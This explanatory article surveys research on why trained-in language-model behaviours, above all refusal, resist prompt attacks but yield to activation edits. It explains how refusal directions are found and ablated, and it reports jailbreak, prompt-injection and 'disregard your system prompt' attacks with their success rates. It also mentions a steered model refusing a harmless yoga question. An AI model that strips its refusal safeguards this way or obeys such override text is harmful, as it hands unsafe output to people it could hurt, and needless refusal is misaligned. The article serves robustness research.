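# Why trained-in behaviour resists prompts but yields to edits of a model's activations

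## What a prompt can change and what an activation edit can change

Post-training, which comes after a language model has learned to predict text, gives the model lasting behaviours. For example, a chatbot declines to help with a crime, speaks as a polite assistant, and sometimes flatters the user, though its developers mostly did not want the flattery. A user can try to stop such a behaviour by writing instructions in the prompt, the text that the model receives, but this often fails. Researchers who run the same model on their own computers can also alter some of the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, and a small alteration often works where instructions did not. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, largely stopped 13 chat models from refusing harmful requests by deleting one direction from the models' internal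 states.

The contrast is easy to demonstrate and rather easy to misread, so it helps to be exact about what each method touches.

### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, then software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. After training, they stay the same for every user and conversation. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text using the weights, so they change with the text.

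Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that the computation runs through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If h is the vector at one token position, a layer updates it in two steps:

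h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into next-token probabilities.

Layers read from the residual stream and add to it; the stream itself does no processing. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a vector inserted halfway through the model can influence every later layer. They also note that no coordinate has a special status, because rotating the whole space along with the matrices that read from it and write to it would give the same model. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions,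 which may involve thousands of coordinates at once.

### What post-training does to a base model

A base model, which has been trained only to predict the next word, continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, treated the prompt as a question and replied in two sentences, giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

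Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Instruction fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective and applies it to questions paired with good answers. Preference fine-tuning trains the model towards whole responses that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. All three change the model's behaviour by changing its weights.

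Three such behaviours recur in research on prompts and edits. Refusal is declining a request, typically because it is harmful. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. A persona is the character a model speaks as. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching a base model, which can voice many characters, to play one in particular, the helpful assistant.

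### Two routes into the computation, and who can take them

A prompt supplies tokens, which the model turns into vectors and processes with its own weights, including any changes made by post-training. An instruction to drop a behaviour is therefore processed by the same weights that produce the behaviour. In an activation edit, the experimenter's code replaces the vector the model has computed at some layer, and the later layers continue from the replacement. Neither method changes the weights. The edit bypasses only the computation that comes before it, so the later layers still use their post-trained weights.

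An activation edit and an extra prompt token can have the same effect on the output of a single attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention step. The head gives each available token a weight and outputs the weighted average of what the tokens contribute. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proved that, under a condition on the head's matrices, adding the right vector to one existing token gives exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given. The vector must raise the existing token's weight to the sum of both weights and shift its contribution to their weighted average. For example, if the existing token has weight 1 and the extra token would have had weight 3, the edited token needs weight 4 and a contribution made up of one quarter its own original contribution and three quarters the extra token's. The proof holds the surrounding states fixed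 and does not establish a match across the whole model.

Access is where the gap is wide. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can write a prompt. To edit activations, someone has to run the weights, or has to get an interface from the developer that allows it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out the usual vocabulary:

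- **Black-box access** lets a person query the model and see its outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations.
- **White-box access** covers everything, including activations, gradients (which give the effect of a small change in each number on the output) and the ability to train the model further.

Read access to a model's activations is enough to study them but not to edit them. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of the leading closed models often get only black-box access, so public research on edits relies on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Safety Institute that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

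What a result shows also depends on the kind of access it assumes. An edit that removes refusal is a practical threat where an attacker holds the weights, but it does not show that a user who can only write prompts could do the same. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, want benchmarks to report separately what edits and prompts can achieve, partly because there is almost never an actual prompt that would produce the edited state.

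### Three edits, with numbers

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, the vector at some position were h = (3, 4), and the behaviour of interest varied along the direction (1, 0). The component of h along that direction is their dot product, 3·1 + 4·0 = 3. All three common edits change this component and leave the second component, 4, unchanged.

**Steering** adds a multiple of a vector v:

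h → h + αv

With α = 2 the result is (5, 4), and with α = −2 it is (1, 4). α sets the strength of the edit, which should be judged relative to the length of h, here 5. Zhu and Zhu therefore express their strengths as multiples of the average activation length at the layer in question, and Lu and colleagues scale theirs in much the same way.

**Ablation** removes the component along a unit vector r, a vector of length 1:

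h → h − (h·r)r

Here ablation gives (3, 4) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 4). Steering with α = −3 would give the same result, but only because this h has a component of 3 along the direction. Steering in this plain form adds the same vector to every activation, while ablation subtracts whatever component is there. If h were (1, 4), ablation would still give (0, 4), but steering with −3 would give (−2, 4), overshooting zero.

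**Capping** holds the component on one side of a threshold τ. Lu and colleagues, who introduced it to keep models in the assistant persona, write it as

h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

When h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and τ = 5, h·v − τ is −2. The minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, and subtracting −2 times v from h gives (5, 4). When τ = 2, the difference is 1, the minimum is 0, and h stays at (3, 4). So despite its name, the formula sets a floor on the component of h along v. Replacing min with max would make it a ceiling, and τ = 2 would then give (2, 4).

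A common mistake is forgetting to scale r to unit length. If r were (2, 0), which points the same way, the ablation formula would give (3, 4) − 6·(2, 0) = (−9, 4), a large push in the opposite direction. Capping also needs a unit vector. Steering works with a vector of any length, but the length changes what α means.

The formulas also don't specify where to apply them, so editing "a single direction" can involve many layers. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer but ablate at every layer, both after the attention step and after the MLP, and at every token position. They ablate at every layer because each layer adds to the running sum, so if a direction is removed only at layer 10, layer 11 can add it back. Lu and colleagues found that capping had a useful effect only when applied at several layers at once, and settled on 8 of 64 layers in one model and 16 of 80 in another.

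### Finding the direction

Nobody hands the experimenter (1, 0). The usual way to get it is the difference in means. One collects texts that show a property and texts that lack it, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the same layer and token position. The average over one group minus the average over the other is the vector:

r = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

If the activations with the property are (3, 4) and (5, 2), their mean is (4, 3). If those without it are (0, 2) and (2, 4), their mean is (1, 3). The difference is (3, 0), and dividing it by its length gives (1, 0). Real sets are larger but still fairly small. Zhu and Zhu use 100 sentences with the property and 100 without it.

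The second coordinate cancelled here because both groups had the same average on it. The method depends on the two groups matching in this way on everything except the property of interest, and most of the effort goes into matching them. If all the harmful requests were also long and all the harmless ones short, the difference would contain length as well as harm, and an edit along it would change both.

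A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that takes an activation and predicts whether the property is present. Its learned weights form a vector, so a probe also yields a direction, which may differ from the difference in means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression fits all the training activations to find the direction that best separates the groups.

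The direction that best separates two classes of activations may be one the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this on models that judge factual statements in truthful and deceptive settings. It breaks the activations into many small features and ranks them twice, by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Changing the features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Some features influenced both, and those are better candidates for a cause. An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but a probe alone can't show whether the model uses it. That takes a causal test, in which one edits the activations along the direction and observes the output.

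### How robust a behaviour is, and where it is stored

We can only say how robust a behaviour is against a specified kind of intervention. The same behaviour can persist under every prompt in a test set and disappear under ablation, and both results are facts about its robustness. People often confuse this with the question of where the behaviour is stored, meaning which weights post-training changed to produce it and which activations carry it while the model runs.

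In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a successful edit as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation. An edit that removes refusal therefore doesn't show that refusal is stored in the edited direction. That direction may be one of several structures that control refusal, since large models often represent the same thing redundantly. An edit can also change several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Lambert thinks of lighter forms of post-training as amplifying behaviour that the base model already had, and if that is right for some behaviour, post-training may have stored very little.

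These pitfalls suggest an order of work. The first step is to measure whether prompting fails, because otherwise there is no asymmetry to explain. The second is to test the edits on the same model and the same questions. The third is to give both methods equal effort, which seldom happens. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, additive steering could use whichever of 36 combinations of layer and strength worked best on a tuning set, while the prompting baseline was one fixed instruction per task. The fourth is to check for artefacts. An edit may stop refusals only because it has damaged the model too badly to form a sentence, and a random vector of the same length might have had the same effect. If the effect survives these checks, it is worth asking how the behaviour is stored, which also requires evidence about the weights, such as a comparison of the model before and after post-training.

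## Testing a trained-in behaviour against prompts

Whether prompting fails to change a behaviour depends on how hard the experimenter tries and on what counts as failure. So before starting, the experimenter has to decide which behaviour to test, how to measure it, what hostile or contrary text to use, and what to compare the result with.

The behaviour should be one the model shows reliably without an attack, because otherwise there is little for an attack to remove. It is easy to measure if a program can check the reply, for instance for a telephone number. Tone and harmfulness need a judge, usually another language model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, checked their judge against three people, who rated 150 replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly a given concept featured in them. The judge matched the human rating exactly 60% of the time, and pairs of people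 matched each other 54% of the time. So the judge did about as well as another person would have, but the score for a single reply is weak evidence.

Prompt attacks differ in how much they adapt to the model's replies. The simplest adds one instruction to every prompt. A conversation of several turns adds more text, which may weaken the behaviour. In a search, a person or a program reads the replies and revises the attack. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which tests whether training has removed a persona, uses both of the harder kinds. One test is a five-turn conversation with follow-up questions written in advance. In another, a second language model makes five successive attempts on each question, and the score comes from the reply that shows the persona most strongly.

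Counting the strongest reply makes sense because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better than this.

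The obvious comparison is the same model without the attack. Another useful comparison is a model that shows the same behaviour for a different reason, usually a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. Suppose a model trained to be sarcastic stays sarcastic when a user tells it to stop. Training may have made the sarcasm robust, or the user's instruction may be too weak to stop sarcasm however it was produced. If the same instruction stops a model that is sarcastic only because of its system prompt, the second explanation looks much less likely.

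### Eleven personas and eight instructions

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of 11 personas. Some concerned style, such as the sarcastic, poetic and remorseful personas. Others involved values, including a sycophantic persona that always agrees and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

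Each persona starts as a list of about ten first-person statements, which Maiya and colleagues call a constitution. Training has two stages. In the first, distillation, another model (GLM 4.5 Air) is given the constitution and plays the persona, and the model in training learns to prefer those replies to its own. In the second, introspection, the distilled model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues fine-tune it on all 12,000 texts. They compared the full procedure with distillation alone, with a system prompt containing the constitution, and with steering.

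Maiya and colleagues had the models answer 500 prompts normally, then again with each of eight instructions appended. Each instruction was one or two sentences long and told the model in some way to drop any role or style. To measure whether the persona survived this attack, they trained a classifier for each of the three models to guess from a reply which of the 11 personas had produced it, and reported each classifier's F1 score averaged over the eight instructions.

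F1 combines two proportions. For the sarcastic persona, precision is the share of replies labelled sarcastic that really came from the sarcastic model, and recall is the share of the sarcastic model's replies that got this label. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the sarcastic model wrote 100 replies and the classifier labelled 80 replies sarcastic, 60 of them correctly, precision would be 0.75, recall 0.6 and F1 about 0.67. The classifier has no "none of these" label, so it must assign even a bland reply to some persona. If the models lost their personas completely, F1 would therefore be near or below 0.09, the score for random guessing among 11 equally common personas.

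With system prompts, the added instructions frequently broke the character, and the models went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but performed poorly on Qwen. The trained models had the highest average F1 across the three, and full character training did better than distillation alone.

The Qwen result is hard to interpret. Maiya and colleagues set the steering strengths by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, so the Qwen setting may have been a poor one. But more strength might not have helped, because the steered Qwen replies were already much less coherent than the trained model's.

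Another problem is that only about half of the eight instructions contradict the persona, by asking for a neutral tone, no style, or the manner of an ordinary assistant. The others ask the model to answer naturally, or in the way that feels most like itself, and a model trained to be sarcastic can obey them by being sarcastic. These instructions suit Maiya and colleagues' question, which was whether training had changed the assistant's default character, and the results are decent evidence that it had. They are weaker evidence that the character resists contrary instructions, because the reported average combines both kinds of instruction.

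A second test used the conversation itself as the attack. The original model, before any persona training, wrote a bland first reply. A trained model then responded to a request to say more, with that reply presented as its own. After distillation alone, F1 was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After full character training, it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. This result is cleaner than the first because nothing in the request invites the model to be itself. However, the test covered only the two trained versions, so it doesn't show how a system prompt or steering would have performed.

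A persona can also survive in replies that are too incoherent to be useful. Steered replies were sometimes so exaggerated that they strayed from the question, and a classifier that detects only sarcasm may still score such replies highly. Maiya and colleagues therefore had GLM 4.5 Air compare pairs of replies for coherence, and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the replies was swapped. The table shows how often the reply from full character training was judged more coherent, with standard errors.

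| Full character training against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

On Gemma, the system prompt nearly tied. The other margins are large, but the judge is the same model that wrote the replies used for distillation, so it may favour text like its own. Maiya and colleagues warn that using a model as judge may have introduced bias and circularity into this comparison and into a separate experiment on which traits the models prefer to express. They recommend using human raters and repeating the work with other judges. Their warning doesn't cover the F1 tests, which have a milder version of the problem because the classifiers were trained to recognise each persona from unattacked replies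 by the same models to the same 500 prompts.

### Attacking a system prompt and an edit with the same text

These persona tests used an activation edit to produce the behaviour and text to attack it. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of suppression. They tried to keep a concept out of the model's replies, using either a system prompt that forbade it or a learned edit.

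Their edit uses a single vector per concept. They train the vector, rather than computing it as a difference in means, so that adding it makes replies with the concept more likely than ordinary ones, and removing the component along it makes ordinary replies more likely. To suppress a concept, they apply the vector with a negative strength. Each reply is rated from 0 to 2 on absence of the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A zero on any of them makes the final score zero, so an edit can't score well by suppressing the concept while ruining the reply.

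Without an attack, system prompts scored higher than the edit, at 1.297 against 1.035 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B version. Wu and colleagues then took 20 concepts that work like simple rules a program can check, and added user messages telling the model to disregard its system prompt. Under this attack, the edit scored 0.870 on the 12B model and 0.734 on the 27B, while the system prompt scored 0.427 and 0.275. Moving the system prompt after the user's message lowered its scores further, to 0.171 and 0.135.

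The tests with and without the attack used different concepts and different ways of checking for them, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the damage done by the attack. The ranking under attack is still informative, but the attack was not a neutral test of the two defences, because it told the model to disregard one of them, the system prompt. An attacker who knew about the edit would presumably write something else.

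The study's other attack filled the prompt with a long series of example exchanges that broke the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the edit again did much better than a system prompt placed before the user's message, but it only matched one placed after the message, the position that had done worst under the first attack. The ranking of the defences therefore depends on which attack text the experimenter chooses.

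### Attackers who read the replies

The persona tests and the suppression tests both used attacks written in advance. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that this is a limitation because fixed prompts don't adjust to the defence, while an attacker who reads the response can learn where the defence works and where it fails. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it adjusts in this way.

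*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful output, and prompt injections, in which an attacker tries to redirect the model by planting text in material it reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

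Some of these defences were filters or extra instructions wrapped around a model, so testing them reveals little about trained-in behaviour. But three trained the model against examples of attacks, and they fared no better. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed on every request in the test. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded on every scenario in a subset where the automated search had succeeded on 69%.

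*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. The experimenters took the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence and averaged these rates over defences. On the model Qwen3-4B, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

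Large commercial models resist far better, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using only the text of their replies. Six fixed templates per request succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An automated search succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively. The template rates count each template as an attempt, while the search rates count a whole search as one. Even if every template success had fallen on a different request, the templates would have worked on only about 1% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

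Three further details of the study matter to anyone designing a test like it.

- **The threshold for success.** Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of five judge models called the reply harmful. For Opus 4.8, this gave 5.8% over the search and a simpler attack combined. Accepting the word of any one judge would have given 10.4%, and requiring all five would have given 1.4%. The loosest rule also makes Opus 4.8 look slightly weaker than the newer Fable 5.1, while the stricter rule makes it look stronger.
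- **Silence.** Fable 5 returned any reply at all to only 56% of attempts, against 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that drew a reply, the search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% and 10.1%. If refusal is the behaviour under test, silence arguably belongs in the score. If the question is how the model behaves once it engages, it doesn't.
- **New text without a search.** The simpler attack rewrote each request once and never saw a reply. It worked on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 but 7.6% against Fable 5.1, where the full search reached 8.8%. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Still, part of the weakness of fixed templates may be that they are old and developers have trained against them.

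A trained-in behaviour can therefore pass a fixed test and still have little robustness, as MetaSecAlign did. Nasr and colleagues go further and argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, because failing to break it doesn't show that it can't be broken. *Open Character Training* used a fixed set of eight instructions. The results support the claim that trained personas survive text that breaks prompted ones, but the researchers didn't search for text that would break the trained ones.

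### Three sources of behaviour under a search

Castillo and colleagues did include a search when they compared several ways to make a model bring a given concept into its replies. Their own method builds the control into a model, Mancelle-3B, during pretraining. Mancelle-3B has a separate input channel that lists features the next stretch of text should or should not have. The part of the model that generates text reads from this channel but can't write back to it. The model normally fills the channel with its own predictions. To steer it, the experimenters replace those predictions with features of the chosen concept.

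The researchers compared the new model with ordinary models given the concept as an instruction in the prompt. The new model's robustness might come more from its training examples than from the channel through which it receives the concept, so they also post-trained an older model, Pythia 2.8B, on the same steered conversations, with the instruction written into the prompt.

Two automated attackers tried to remove the concept by adding text to the user's question. The first was a language model that proposed up to eight revisions and kept each one only if it weakened the concept. The second was a small model trained by reinforcement learning for 40 steps, which received no reward if the reply lost its fluency. A third attack used a soft prompt, a set of vectors optimized with gradients and fed in where token vectors would normally go. These vectors need not correspond to real words, so this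 attack is stronger than anything a user could type. The table gives average concept scores, on a scale of 0 to 2, before and after each attack. The starting scores vary slightly because each attack had its own unattacked run.

| Source of the concept | Revised text | Trained attacker | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel (Mancelle-3B) | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Prompt alone (Qwen2.5 3B) | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
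| Prompt plus post-training (Pythia 2.8B) | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |

A single proposal from the first attacker halved the prompted behaviour's score on Qwen, from 1.24 to 0.62. Post-training helped a good deal against the same attacker, and the post-trained Pythia finished with the highest score of the three. Testing with only that attacker would have made Pythia look the most resistant, but the trained attacker pushed its score below Mancelle-3B's, and the soft prompt removed about two thirds of its score.

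The scores are absolute because the share of behaviour that survives can be misleading. Steering Qwen with a difference in means kept 84% of its score under the first attacker, close to Mancelle-3B's 92%, but its score started at only 0.87 and fell to 0.73. When counting the concepts that the trained attacker broke, Castillo and colleagues therefore included only those that the method had clearly produced in a fluent reply to begin with. They called a concept broken if its score then fell by at least 0.5 while fluency fell by no more than 0.5. The attacker broke 37 of 39 concepts for the prompted Qwen, 21 of 47 for the post-trained Pythia and 2 of 37 for Mancelle-3B.

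These models differ in much besides the source of the concept, including their pretraining data. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained two more models on the same data, a version with the channel that has about 400 million parameters and an ordinary model of nearly the same size. After each of the input attacks, the version with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method used on the ordinary model scored above 0.83. Measured by the share of its original score that each kept, the two looked about equally robust, because the ordinary model had never shown the concepts strongly.

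Finally, they attacked the activations by subtracting a direction for the concept from the residual stream three quarters of the way through each model. They measured how much of the concept they could remove while keeping at least 80% of the original fluency. With a difference-in-means direction, they removed 39% of the concept score from Mancelle-3B, compared with 8% for the first text attacker. For the prompted Qwen, the edit removed only 11%, while text removed 74%.

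In this study, the behaviour that best resisted text yielded more to an edit than the prompted behaviour, which resisted text less. The size of the contrast is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 39% runs from 17% to 46%, and a direction taken from a probe removed only 15% from Mancelle-3B and 7% from Qwen. Castillo and colleagues did not try the edit on the post-trained Pythia, whose behaviour is the closest in their study to an ordinary trained-in one.

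## Finding and editing the direction behind refusal

Refusal is the clearest case of a trained-in behaviour that resists prompts but can be changed by editing the model's activations. In an early comparison of the two methods, though, an edit aimed directly at refusal had almost no effect.

### An early comparison on Llama 2

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 13B chat on 100 requests for harmful content. The model refused all the standard requests they began with because these were so blatant, so they had another language model reword them to be less obvious. The rewording made about a tenth of the requests harmless. Llama 2 responded to 39% of the reworded requests without any intervention.

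They tried to raise that rate with text by putting 100 statements about being willing to respond in front of each request. To raise it with an edit, they rewrote statements about refusing as yes-or-no questions, recorded the activations for each answer, and used the average difference as a refusal vector. They made other vectors the same way for the model's representation of the user, such as whether the user is selfish. One of these, for a user who prefers coffee to tea, was a control, since that preference should have no bearing on refusal.

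| Intervention | Response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Statements about being willing to respond | 38% |
| Refusal vector, subtracted | 42% |
| Coffee-drinker vector, added | 45% |
| Statements presenting the user as curious | 46% |
| Selfish-user vector, subtracted | 53% |

The paper reports rises relative to the baseline of 7.7% for the refusal vector and 35% for the selfish-user vector, which are about 3 and 14 percentage points. Three extra responses in 100 could easily be chance, and the coffee vector produced six. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the refusal vector affected refusal. It is also a weak test of prompting, because nobody revised the statements after seeing the model's replies.

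The evidence for the selfish-user vector is stronger. It produced the highest of 26 steering results, so some of its lead is probably luck, but subtracting the vectors for closed-minded and unlawful users also gave 48% each. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think these edits make the model interpret a request more charitably. When they copied the edited activations into a second prompt that asked about the user's motives, the model described innocent motives. If they are right, the edit prevents the refusal by changing an earlier judgement about who is asking.

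*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the model's own persona. A vector for a compliant persona suppressed refusal, although it pointed in a quite different direction from the refusal vector. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. It would be −1 if the persona vector were just the refusal vector reversed. Because these values are negative, a strong enough push along the persona vector would still reduce the refusal component somewhat, so the cosine similarities alone don't show how the persona vector suppresses refusal.

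### Taking the direction out and putting it in

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at many places in the model, and each place gave a candidate vector. They then used separate instructions to choose the vector that best controlled refusal without much changing the replies to harmless requests.

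They tested this vector in two ways. The first was ablation, which removes the component along the direction to test whether the models need it to refuse harmful requests. Unedited, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction ablated, they stopped refusing most of them and gave unsafe replies.

The second was addition, which tests whether the vector is sufficient to cause refusal even when a request is harmless. In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the vector made the model refuse. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

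"Necessary" and "sufficient" mean less here than they may seem to. Showing that one direction is necessary doesn't rule out that others are necessary too, and the added vector was sufficient only with the rest of the model working normally. The tests also don't show what the direction represents. In its reply about yoga, Gemma declined and gave danger as the reason, and Arditi and colleagues accept that their "refusal direction" may represent harm or danger instead.

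They also compared the edit with prompt attacks on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. For this comparison they changed the weights permanently, which they prove is equivalent to ablating the direction. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, according to the benchmark's classifier. The searched suffix is a string that an automated search finds for each request and appends to it. The search uses the model's gradients, so it needs white-box access even though it outputs only text.

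| Model | No attack | Human-written jailbreaks | Searched suffix | Ablation | Ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 42.2 | not reported | 78.0 | 79.2 |

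The edit is more effective than human-written jailbreaks in every comparison. It only matches the search on the two smaller Qwen models, and it is less effective than the search on all three sizes of Llama 2 when the default system prompt is in place. That system prompt contains safety guidelines, and leaving it out made the edit far more effective. But the paper gives no figures for the text attacks without the system prompt, so they can't be compared with the last column. Further tests led Arditi and colleagues to suspect that, besides any effect of the prompt's wording, the two families differ in how they respond to system prompts in general.

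A successful text attack can work through the same direction as the edit. One experiment on Qwen 1.8B measured how strongly the activations pointed along the refusal direction when a suffix that defeated refusal was added to harmful requests. The refusal component fell to near its level for harmless requests, whereas it stayed high with a random suffix of the same length. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the successful suffix. The experiment tested only one suffix on one small model. It didn't include an ordinary instruction to comply, which presumably leaves the refusal component high.

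*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of edit also nearly eliminated refusal in newer open-weight models from four families, acting as agents, while largely preserving their general abilities. Models that reason before they answer are more complicated. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the reasoning text also influences whether these models refuse.

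### Why the two studies found such different effects

Subtracting one refusal vector gained three percentage points, while ablating another made the model comply with most harmful requests. The choice of model can't explain this difference, because both studies tested Llama 2 13B.

The most likely cause is the contrast set, the two groups of texts whose activations the researchers compare. A yes-or-no question about refusing makes the model choose an answer without refusing anything. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which vectors from multiple-choice questions changed refusal in multiple-choice answers but not in longer replies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) supports this explanation with results from Llama 3.1 8B, where the refusal direction was more active when the model refused open-ended questions than when it was given multiple-choice ones. On Qwen3 8B, the gap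 was close to zero.

The vectors from *Who's asking?* show the problem. Ghandeharioun and colleagues made one vector for refusing and another for complying, which should be roughly opposite. But the two were very similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and then grew more alike again. Each vector was the difference between answering "yes" and answering "no", so each probably captured a good deal about answering "yes" along with whatever it captured about refusal.

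Other differences between the two studies would have the same effect. Ghandeharioun and colleagues edited one layer, while Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer. The reworded requests also left less room for an increase, because the model already responded to 39% of them. Arditi and colleagues chose each model's vector for its effect on refusal, whereas Ghandeharioun and colleagues used one layer for all their vectors. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

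### Many directions work, and one is often enough

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found many directions that mediate refusal, not just the single direction in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. Wollschläger's team used gradients, rather than averages of activations, to search for vectors that would make the model refuse when added. Ablating the same vectors should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

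They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. Take n perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ and form every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

With two vectors, this gives the quarter of a plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues call the region a cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one by one. More of these directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened with fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones.

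Perpendicular directions look like separate mechanisms, because removing one from an activation doesn't change the component along the other. But that is true only at the point of the edit. The later layers process the edited activation, and when Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other grew weaker further on. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Directions a and b are *representationally independent* if, at every layer,

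cos(h, a) = cos(h after ablating b, a)

and the same holds with a and b exchanged. In other words, ablating one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other, even many layers later.

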